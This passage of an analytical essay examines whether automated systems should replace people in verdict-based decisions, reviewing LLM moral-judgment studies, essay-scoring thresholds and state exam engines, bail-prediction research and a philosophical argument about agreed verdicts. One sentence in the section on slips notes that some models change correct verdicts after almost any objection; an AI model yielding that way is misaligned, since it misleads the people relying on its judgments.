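If people would judge two descriptions of the same events alike, a system that gives them different verdicts must contradict the agreed verdict at least once. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often models' verdicts change in this way, using 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. They changed the way each story was told but kept its central conflict, and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault.

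Small edits to a post, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, because the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time when they judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. Changing the instructions had a larger effect, and the models gave the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time when the instructions were moved or the explanation was requested before the verdict.

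Most of this instability was in morally ambiguous cases, so it probably causes fewer misses than these figures suggest. The models are also old by current standards. The effect of viewpoint is still a concern for a benefit office, because some claimants write their own letters and others have an adviser who presents their case in the third person. The office can choose one set of instructions and test it, but it has no control over the viewpoint from which a case is written.

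People are inconsistent too when a question is reworded. Sixteen of Pochampally's scenarios were rewordings of others. The students gave the same decision on both versions 83 percent of the time, and the ten models did so between 81 and 100 percent of the time. The question's format affected some models much more than others. Across five equivalent formats, how often the model chose to act changed by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

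### How current models do on clear cases

On the 79 scenarios where the students were unanimous, the models gave the students' answer between 60.8 and 83.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, so even the best one missed about one verdict in six. On the 70 scenarios where the students split two to one, the models gave the majority's answer between 39.1 and 62.0 percent of the time.

Some of these misses may have little to do with the models. Chance alone would have made the students unanimous on about 26 of the 156 scenarios, and when two of them agreed, the third gave the same answer only 74 to 80 percent of the time. The models also seem to have struggled because they lacked a clear rule. When Pochampally gave three of them a written policy that settled each case, they scored between 97.3 and 100 percent, but officials who judge "good reason" have no such policy.

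Models do better when they sort texts into well-defined categories. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. They labelled the texts themselves and compared their answers with those of 13 models. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models. On another labelling task, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports error rates of 3.8 to 10.1 percent on 79 cases where people were confident, and 23.8 to 47.6 percent on 21 cases where they were unsure.

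A system sometimes misses a verdict because the people who agreed on it were wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which most human annotators disagreed with most models about a conversation. The annotators had made systematic mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a related category without considering the definition they were given. An office should check that its panel applied the right standard before blaming the system.

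The newest models in these studies are a generation old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong, and a family only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly.

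Individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they succeeded in an average of 85.8 percent of families.

This stricter score exaggerates the risk to any one claimant, whose case the office would normally decide once, but it is more useful for showing how the errors are distributed. If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61 percent of families. The models did much better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but rarely failed on the other three. A benefit system with such errors would repeatedly fail claimants in the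 same unusual situation, and adding a second model as a check might not help them.

Models were also no more accurate on these questions when more people agreed on the answer. Across all 18 models, accuracy was 89 percent on original questions that all four people had solved and 93 percent on those that three had solved. This differs from the results on texts, probably because 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People find such tasks easy, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions, also found that models were consistently weak on them. These questions have factual answers, so the results do not show how well models judge excuses. But a system that misreads a scanned letter can reach the wrong verdict even if it understands the rule.

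### Which causes better models remove

Newer models are more consistent and have better vision. The table gives results from Kelly and colleagues, with each model at its highest tested reasoning level. The last three columns show the percentage of families in which a model got all 16 answers right.

| Model | Single try | All families | Maths and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
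| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Letting a model reason for longer helps much more with some errors than with others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning level of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose by 42.4 percentage points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision. An office whose system misreads scans would probably gain more from a newer model or typed documents than from paying for more reasoning.

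Better models also make the choice of training labels less important, because they can follow detailed written instructions. The office still has to write down the exceptions and test the system against people's verdicts, not against a list of features. It is harder to rule out that the system relies on the wrong cue. Current models respond to much more than keywords, but in 8 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, a model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The same error could harm a claimant whose case looks routine except for one decisive fact.

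A better model cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded. If Ada wrote only "I forgot" on her form, the most capable model has no more information about her than the weakest. The more capable model might detect that information is missing, but the office would have to give it a way to send her questions, wait for her answer before stopping the money, and have someone phone her if she does not reply.

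## How exam authorities decide whether a machine may mark essays

School exam authorities have used programs to mark essays for years, and they usually require a program to match human markers to a stated degree before its marks count. In marking, as in judging excuses, the right answer is settled by verdicts that people agree on, and the programs work by imitating people. Exam authorities have already tried the kind of requirement the benefit office would need.

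### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a program that is one mark away from a person counts as badly wrong as one that is six marks away. Most researchers who study essay marking use quadratic weighted kappa instead. It squares each difference, so a gap of one mark counts as 1, a gap of two as 4 and a gap of six as 36:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

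Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena's *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* gives an example small enough to work out by hand, in which a person and a program each mark three essays.

| Essay | Person's mark | Program's mark | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The average squared difference is 2/3, or about 0.67. To find the average expected by chance, we pair each of the person's marks with each of the program's marks. Three of the nine pairs match, four differ by one mark and two differ by two, so this average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 9, or about 1.33. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.50.

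If the person and the program had both given the third essay a 4, they would have disagreed as much as before, but the difference expected by chance would rise to 28/9, or about 3.11, and kappa would rise to 0.79. The program's mistakes would look smaller only because the essays varied more in quality.

Kappa also depends on how an authority combines the marks of two people. Doewes and colleagues trained programs on a public collection of student essays known as ASAP. For one essay question, a program's kappa was 0.66 when its target was the average of the two human marks and 0.74 when its target was the sum of the same marks. Doubling every mark does not change kappa, so the likely cause is that an average such as 3.5 has to be rounded to a whole mark. Texas adds the marks, so a sixth-grader can get up to 10 points from two scorers who each award up to five, according to the Texas Education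 Agency's *2026 STAAR 6 RLA Scoring Guide* (2026).

### The usual thresholds

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer published a framework for evaluating automated scoring, and testing organisations still use its thresholds. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three of them:

- Quadratic weighted kappa between the program and people should be at least 0.70.
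- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.
- The standardised mean difference should be below 0.15. This is the gap between the program's average mark and people's average mark, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely marks vary.

The first threshold is a correlation of 0.70 between the program's marks and human marks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of marks that the other accounts for, so a program that just passes accounts for about half (0.49) of the variation in human marks, and the rest is error. Requiring half is a convention that does not reflect how much a wrong mark harms a student. Doewes and colleagues also describe 0.70 as a criterion for programs that work alongside human markers, so it is a weak basis for letting a program mark alone.

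The second threshold depends on how well people agree. If two people reach a kappa of 0.85, the program needs more than 0.75. The third rules out a program that ranks essays well but is too harsh or too generous overall. If the standard deviation is two marks, the program's average must be within 0.3 marks of the average people give.

### Passing the thresholds without marking well

Casabianca and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS found that a program passed easily on one test question, with a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, but was poor at predicting true scores. A response's true score is the average mark it would get if a very large number of people marked it. The program's squared error in predicting true scores was 25% lower than the error from giving every response the same average mark.

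These results are hard to reconcile. On a single set of responses, a kappa of 0.86 and nearly equal averages would mean that the program removed at least 43 percent of the error. The figures probably come from different sets of responses, or from a poor estimate of how often people make mistakes. Estimating true scores requires responses that at least two people have marked, and these can be scarce. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues went on to study, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human marks. An authority that checked only kappa and the averages would have missed the discrepancy.

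A fixed threshold also ignores errors in the human marks. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out how high kappa can go when people's marks are unreliable. Suppose that 60 percent of the variation in one person's marks reflects real differences between essays and 40 percent is error. Averaging two people's marks halves the error, so real differences make up 60 / (60 + 20), or 75 percent, of the variation in the average. Uto's formulas then give these results:

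| Comparison | Calculation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect program with the average of two people | √0.75 | 0.87 |
| A program as error-prone as one person with the average of two people | √(0.60 × 0.75) | 0.67 |
| One person with another | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An authority that required 0.70 would reject a program as accurate as the person it was meant to replace. The threshold creates a similar problem with ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by English learners, where a program as accurate as one person would average 0.58 and a perfect one 0.82. The better of two programs that Uto considers averaged 0.69, although its developers tested it on a different selection of the essays.

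The thresholds can also be too lenient. On one ASAP question, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.85 and a program reached 0.76. The program meets both thresholds because 0.76 is above 0.70 and only 0.09 below the human figure. But a program as accurate as one person would have reached 0.89. The second threshold is lenient because it compares the program with the average of two people, but each person with only one other. The benefit office's system likewise looked better against the majority than against a single caseworker.

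Uto assumes in his formulas that markers make independent errors. If they share a bias, even an ideal program may not reach the ceiling he calculates. Authorities could still use his method to set a separate threshold for each exam, since it needs only essays that two people have marked.

### Texas

In spring 2024, Texas students from third grade to high school wrote 9,690,388 short answers and essays for the reading and writing part of STAAR, the state's standardised tests. A scoring engine made by Cambium Assessment marked about 72 percent of them without a human scorer, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that the agency hired almost 10,000 fewer human scorers than in the previous year, saving about $9.8 million. The marks can affect who runs a school district, because the state has taken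 over districts with low scores.

The system works in four steps:

1. Cambium trains the engine on responses from earlier tests that people have marked.
2. The engine marks every response from the new test. The system sends about 10 percent to people at random, along with responses that have unusual features and those on which the engine has low confidence.
3. People mark these responses without seeing the engine's marks, and the human mark counts.
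4. Cambium retrains the engine on some of the randomly chosen responses, and the engine marks everything again. People then mark any further responses that the new version flags.

Cambium measures the engine's confidence by training another model to predict whether the engine's mark will match the final human mark. People mark the responses in the lowest tenth. The original and retrained versions of the engine each flagged their own lowest tenth, so low confidence accounted for 16.5 percent of essays. Random selection accounted for 9 percent and unusual features for 3.7 percent.

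For short answers, the agency allowed the engine's rate of exact agreement with people to be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. Its kappa could be at most 0.10 below theirs, and the standardised mean difference could be at most 0.15. Two people separately marked each essay for ideas and for conventions, such as grammar and spelling, and the agency added their marks. For these totals, it required a kappa of at least 0.70 and a standardised mean difference of at most 0.15, but set no minimum for exact agreement.

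All 24 questions met the criteria on the full random sample. On short answers, the engine matched the human mark 87.1 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed 84.8 percent of the time. On essays, its kappa was between 0.81 and 0.92. Requiring an engine to match human marks is therefore workable even for millions of responses, as long as people independently mark a random sample.

However, the full random sample was a flawed test because it included responses that Cambium had used to retrain the engine. On a smaller, held-out sample, the engine failed on one tenth-grade short-answer question, where its exact agreement was 7.1 points below that of two people. On the full sample, the gap was 4.6 points and the engine passed. The held-out sample was also flawed, since most of the data that Cambium received for retraining were responses on which two people had agreed, and these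 are probably easier to mark.

The engine also differed widely from human markers on many essays, despite the high kappas. For ideas in sixth-grade essays, scored from 0 to 6, kappa was 0.88, but the engine was at least two points away from the human total on 12.9 percent of essays. Across all grades and both criteria, the figure was between 7 and 13 percent. Some of these differences may be human mistakes, and the agency gives no comparable figure for a second pair of human markers. It also doesn't show how often the engine differed from the human markers when both of them had given the same mark, which is the closest equivalent to a miss.

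The agency also checked the results for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students and students still learning English. The engine met the criteria for every group on essays. On average, it gave English learners slightly higher marks for ideas than people did, by 0.04 standard deviations. It failed only on the same tenth-grade short-answer question, where exact agreement was 5.5 points below the human rate for boys and 5.8 points below for English learners. These results are good reason to doubt that the engine was generally harsher on any of these groups, but group averages can't show whether it misjudged a particular student.

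The low-confidence responses were harder for both people and the engine to mark. On short answers in this group, two people agreed exactly 78.9 percent of the time, and the engine agreed with people 72.5 percent of the time. On essays, most of the engine's kappas were below 0.70, and the lowest was 0.38. Handing these responses back to people therefore removed many of the engine's worst marks, but not its high-confidence mistakes.

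About 10 percent of essays received an automatic zero under fixed rules, with no human marker. These included blank responses, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copied the reading passage or the question. The agency left all of these out when it calculated how well the engine matched human markers, so its results cannot show whether a person would have given some of the non-blank ones a point.

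### Requests for human marking in Texas

The Dallas school district asked the state to have people rescore about 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44 percent received higher scores, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. In 2025 the share was nearly 40 percent. The district chose which tests to send and had to pay $50 for each one whose score did not rise, so it had good reason to choose those that looked too low. Even a random selection would have produced many increases, because the engine and people gave exactly the same total on only 49 to 61 percent of essays for each criterion. If their differences went equally in both directions, human marking would raise about 20 to 25 percent of the totals.

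The Dallas figures therefore do not measure the engine's error rate, but a changed mark can matter a great deal to a student. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that at one high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing to passing their English exam. Some of those students would no longer have to take remedial English the following year.

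Since the December 2025 tests, Texas has rescored essays without waiting for a request whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency (2026) told schools in January. A state law will require human rescoring of certain tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This approach has people recheck scores where a single point matters most, but it will not help a student who has wrongly lost so many points that the total is far below the next level.

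The engine was still in use in 2026. That year, about 27,200 students gained credit after people reviewed very short typed answers, none of which the engine had marked, according to The Texas Tribune. The Texas Education Agency said reviewers might accept "ferst" for "first". As of July 2026, the agency listed no study of the engine's marking more recent than the one for spring 2024. A program that passed in 2024 may not match people's marks as well on new questions, so the public needs recent results to know whether it still meets the criteria.

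### New Jersey

New Jersey introduced new state tests from Cambium in spring 2026. Government Technology reports that an automated system had marked about 90 percent of student essays without a human marker the year before. For the new tests, Cambium assumed in its proposal that people would mark 25 percent of responses. In July 2026, the New Jersey Department of Education's *2026 NJSLA A and NJGPA A Standard Setting presentation* (2026) attributed a delay in reporting results partly to "extensive hand scoring" of writing. The department expects to give districts the spring 2027 results by 30 June 2027.

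The department says the system regularly checks whether the engine's marks match human marks. But when someone requested reliability and score-accuracy data under the state's public-records law, the department replied that nobody had calculated them yet (*NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026). That request was about the tests in general, and Cambium may have run separate checks on its engine. Still, a requirement that the engine match human marks gives parents little assurance if they cannot see whether it was met.

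### Massachusetts

In 2023, people marked all the essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2023). The department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* reports that by 2025, an engine gave the first mark to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people checked 10 percent of them. In grade 10, the engine and a person each marked every essay.

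In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' marks did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, read three of them. Two of the marks seemed to be off by one or two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays marked again. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong marks because of what the state education department called a temporary technical issue, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

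The usual thresholds could not have detected this fault. Suppose all 1,400 marks were six points too low, the engine otherwise marked normally, and the standard deviation was two points. The errors would have lowered kappa and changed the standardised mean difference by less than 0.01 each. An engine with a kappa of 0.85 would still have passed comfortably, even though 1,400 students had lost most of their marks.

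Checking a tenth of the essays should have worked better. If the checks were random and drawn from all the affected essays, people would have read about 140 of them. A supervisor who looked at each large disagreement could have found an essay that the engine scored 0 and a person scored 6. But a supervisor who looked only at average agreement would have missed those 140 essays among about 75,000 others. An authority that wants to catch such errors should therefore investigate individual large gaps between scores as well as calculate kappa.

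Massachusetts has kept automated marking. In a 2026 Q&A, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education says it uses both people and an engine to mark essays and extended responses, which are shorter. Students in grades 3 to 5 will write extended responses instead of essays from spring 2027, according to Cognia's *MCAS 2027 Test Design Changes for Grades 3 8 ELA* (2026).

The Lowell teacher could find the error because the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. Someone who knew what good work looked like could compare the essay with its mark before the results became final. If a benefit claimant's letter is judged just as wrongly, there may be nobody to make that comparison before the payment stops.

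## Whether missing agreed verdicts is a reason to refuse a system

When an exam authority requires a program to match human markers, it treats their marks as the measure of a correct mark. The claim that a system should not replace competent people if it fails to match the verdicts they agree on treats those verdicts in the same way. The argument for this claim has three premises and a conclusion:

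1. In a verdict-settled task, the way competent people apply a standard to clear cases partly fixes what the standard means.
2. A system that departs from those clear cases is not applying that standard.
3. People are entitled to be judged by the standard in force.
4. Such a system should therefore not replace the people who apply the standard.

### Clear cases and the meaning of a standard

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Anyone who denies that a car is a vehicle has misunderstood the word. In the invented benefit office, the agreed verdicts roughly correspond to the core of "good reason" and the split cases to its penumbra,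 although some of the agreement is due to chance.

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people who share a language must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. Somebody has to apply a definition, and if a second rule explained how, somebody would have to apply that rule too. Under the British guidance on missed appointments, officials should ask what a reasonable person would have done. A longer version might add that the claimant's difficulty must be serious, but officials would then have to judge what counts as serious. At some point, they have to recognize a clear case when they see one. An official who penalized a claimant for missing an appointment while unconscious in hospital would not know what "good reason" means, even if he could recite the guidance.

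Premise 1 includes the word "partly" because statutes, court rulings and a rule's purpose also help determine what the rule means. Officials can therefore all be wrong about a standard, which is a problem for premise 3.

Some American judges have started asking language models what words mean. In a 2024 insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and he later asked about "physically restrained". *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models' interpretations of legal language are unstable and do not match human judgments. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also oppose treating models' answers as evidence of what a legal text means. Even the judges who consult chatbots assume that the models reflect how people ordinarily use words. This supports premise 1, since it makes people's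 usage the measure of whether the model is right.

### Tasks that later facts settle

Premise 1 covers only verdict-settled tasks, where people's agreement determines the correct answer. It doesn't cover judging whether a tumour is malignant or whether a defendant will return to court, because later facts settle those questions regardless of what a panel agrees. On such tasks, machines can outperform people by disagreeing with them when they are wrong.

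In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions, such as which patients would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. One reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, while a person may weigh it differently after a bad night's sleep.

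Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this early research visionary but doubt how robust its evidence is. Studies of hiring, for example, covered only people the employer had hired, so nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have done. Employers also want more from an employee than a high score on whatever the formula predicts.

### Predicting who will return to court

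Kleinberg and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by studying bail. Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear.

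The researchers trained a program to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, based on their age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on defendants who were not in the training data. It flagged 1 percent of defendants as especially risky. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

This does not yet show that judges misjudge risk, because a lenient judge might knowingly release risky people. The researchers also could not count how many jailed defendants would have returned to court, because those defendants were not released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

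Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so the two groups saw similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the program did, the stricter judges would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the detainees they added, relative to the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done, because it concerns only defendants whom the lenient judges released.

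The researchers then simulated a court that released people in order of predicted risk. It could have had 24.7 percent fewer failures to appear without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8 percent fewer people without more failures to appear, while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden facts, but no court had tried the program.

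*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes a later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Using a program's decisions where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but the effect of using them everywhere was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs jailing people against the risks of releasing them.

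### A program that did worse than the judge

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a different result in an experiment with real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge could release people without payment or require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool that Wang and colleagues also examined. The tool scores defendants using their age and about eight facts about their record and charges, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

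Random selection solves much of the selective labels problem because it lets the researchers compare the number of mistakes in the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 defendants. With the tool, the judge releases 700 people who stay out of trouble, and without it, 690. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble if released, but the number should be about the same in both groups. Without the tool, the judge must therefore have imposed needless bail on about ten more people.

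The data covered 1,891 hearings. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge required cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the tool would have required it in 36 percent. Showing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have done. They still found that it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about failures to appear and new violent crimes, in particular by requiring bail from more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a language model also made the results worse, although that model is now old.

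These findings do not contradict the New York study, because that program learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Wisconsin tool adds up a few points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six pretrial tools, including the Wisconsin one, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in published tests, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers are still testing the Wisconsin tool. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah and also takes account of the text of affidavits, the sworn statements that police write to justify an arrest.

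Evidence about untrained people is mixed too. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, the commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the workers did well partly because the researchers told them after each prediction whether it was right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback, and judges rarely get it.

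In tasks where outcomes settle which decisions were right, a court has to check those outcomes, because a difference between a program's decisions and the judges' does not show which are better. Both the New York program and the Wisconsin tool differed from the judges, but the first would probably have improved on their decisions and the second would have done worse. If a program contradicts a prediction that every judge would make, somebody should find out why, but that alone is not a reason to refuse the program.

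### Knee pain that radiologists did not explain

Doctors can also agree on a measure that leaves something out. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a disease of the joints, by looking for particular signs on an X-ray. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) reports that the standard grading scale came from mid-twentieth-century research on a white British population. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose knees receive the same grade. The additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or radiologists may not be looking for the right signs.

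Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, studied 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients scored an average of 10.6 points worse than other patients on a pain questionnaire. The researchers trained a program on X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They trained it on 2,877 participants and tested it on the other 1,295, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes.

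The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial difference in pain, and the program's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades missed. Surgeons rely on these grades to decide whom to operate on, so some Black patients may be missing out on surgery that would help them.

A hospital that refused any program that contradicted radiologists would have rejected this one, and lost a better account of its patients' pain. But the patient's experience, rather than the radiologists' verdict, determines how much a knee hurts. The case is therefore a good objection to applying the stopping rule to every task, but a poor one to premise 1. If a hospital asked the program for a grade on the standard scale, its answer would be wrong whenever it ignored the signs that define the grade. Grote and Keeling also point out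 that the study does not explain what causes the additional pain, and that nobody can easily tell which features of the knee the program uses.

### Decisions that join a prediction to a judgment

Many decisions combine both types of task. Balagopalan and colleagues observe that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. Whether a defendant will return to court is a factual question, but someone must also decide how high the risk of not returning must be before a judge may jail them. That is a question about liberty, which no later event can answer.

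Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 20 percent chance of failing to appear. Jailing them all would prevent about 200 missed court dates but also detain about 800 people who would have appeared. At a 40 percent risk, the figures would be 400 and 600. With a perfect estimate of the risk, a judge would still have to decide which of these trade-offs is acceptable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise say that choosing the threshold is a normative matter.

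A court can therefore test the two parts separately. It can check the predictions against what defendants did, and check the system's standard for when a risk justifies jail against the law and a panel's agreed verdicts. The court should run both tests, because a system can pass one and fail the other.

The parts can be hard to separate, as in the New York data. Judges there were especially likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. They may have misjudged the risk by paying too much attention to the charge. But the average stay in a New York jail was about two months, and a judge might think this too long for somebody accused of a petty offence, even if that person will probably miss a hearing. New York law did not allow judges to consider this, so under the law as written, release was a mistake either way. Where the law does allow it, a system that jailed such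 a defendant could predict her behaviour correctly and still contradict a verdict that every competent judge would reach.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law defines them so narrowly. They say it would be foolish to conclude that a program that predicts reoffending well can therefore improve sentencing, since judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

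A benefit office could make this error without noticing, because the system's accuracy figures for predicting missed appointments would look excellent. People in a money crisis probably do miss more appointments, so the system might rate Ada as a high risk, while the caseworkers excuse her because of the same crisis. If the office used the predictions to decide who had good reason for missing an appointment, it would penalise people for the facts that excuse them.

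### Slips and misunderstandings

Premise 2 seems too strong if it means that a single miss proves a system is applying a different standard. A caseworker who misreads a date and rejects a valid excuse still understands what a good reason is. Once a colleague points out the date, she changes her verdict. The invented office's system matched 665 of 700 agreed verdicts, and a supervisor would normally say that a trainee with this record understood the standard. Some of the misses may also be cases where people agreed only by chance, which are not clear cases.

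The pattern of the misses is better evidence than any single miss. In the earlier example, 100 of the 700 agreed verdicts concerned claimants in debt. If the system's 35 misses were random, about five would fall among those 100, but 20 did. The system apparently gives debt less weight than people do, so it is applying a different standard to these claimants even though it matches 95 percent of the agreed verdicts overall.

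An office can also point out a fact that a language model seems to have overlooked. If the model then changes its verdict, it may only have misread the file. But some models change their verdicts after almost any objection, so the office should also challenge some of the correct ones. If the model changes those just as readily, its corrections are not evidence that it understands the standard.

A system can contradict one official's decision without contradicting a standard that officials share. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict what judges would decide, then simulated a court that released defendants in order of how likely judges were to release them. The simulated court did much better than the judges. Real judges sometimes departed from the predicted decisions, perhaps because of a mood or the defendant's appearance, and these departures made their decisions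 worse on average. A system that disagrees with a particular decision may therefore be applying the judges' own approach more consistently than they do.

The result does not justify contradicting agreed verdicts. Three caseworkers who judge a file separately will seldom all make the same mistake, so when they agree, their verdict is already free of much of the inconsistency that the imitation removed. The result is a good reason to test a system against a panel's fresh verdicts instead of the office's past decisions.

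A slip harms a claimant as much as a misunderstanding does. If a system slips more often than the staff do, the office has a reason to refuse it even though premise 2 does not apply. Premise 2 adds a reason to refuse a system that makes few mistakes overall but consistently gets one kind of clear case wrong.

### Agreed verdicts that are unlawful or unjust

Officials may agree on a verdict that is legally wrong. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar questions. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges were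 more easily swayed by sympathy, although it was legally irrelevant.

The model may have followed the law better than the judges did, or experienced judges may know when a strict reading of precedent would produce an unfair result. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces a Washington Post comment on the experiment suggesting that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is right. It is also limited evidence about agreed verdicts, because it uses a single case and compares average tendencies in groups of about eight judges.

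In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, their summary of the research, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support judges rather than reproduce everything they do. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in a later public lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, despite their growing sophistication.

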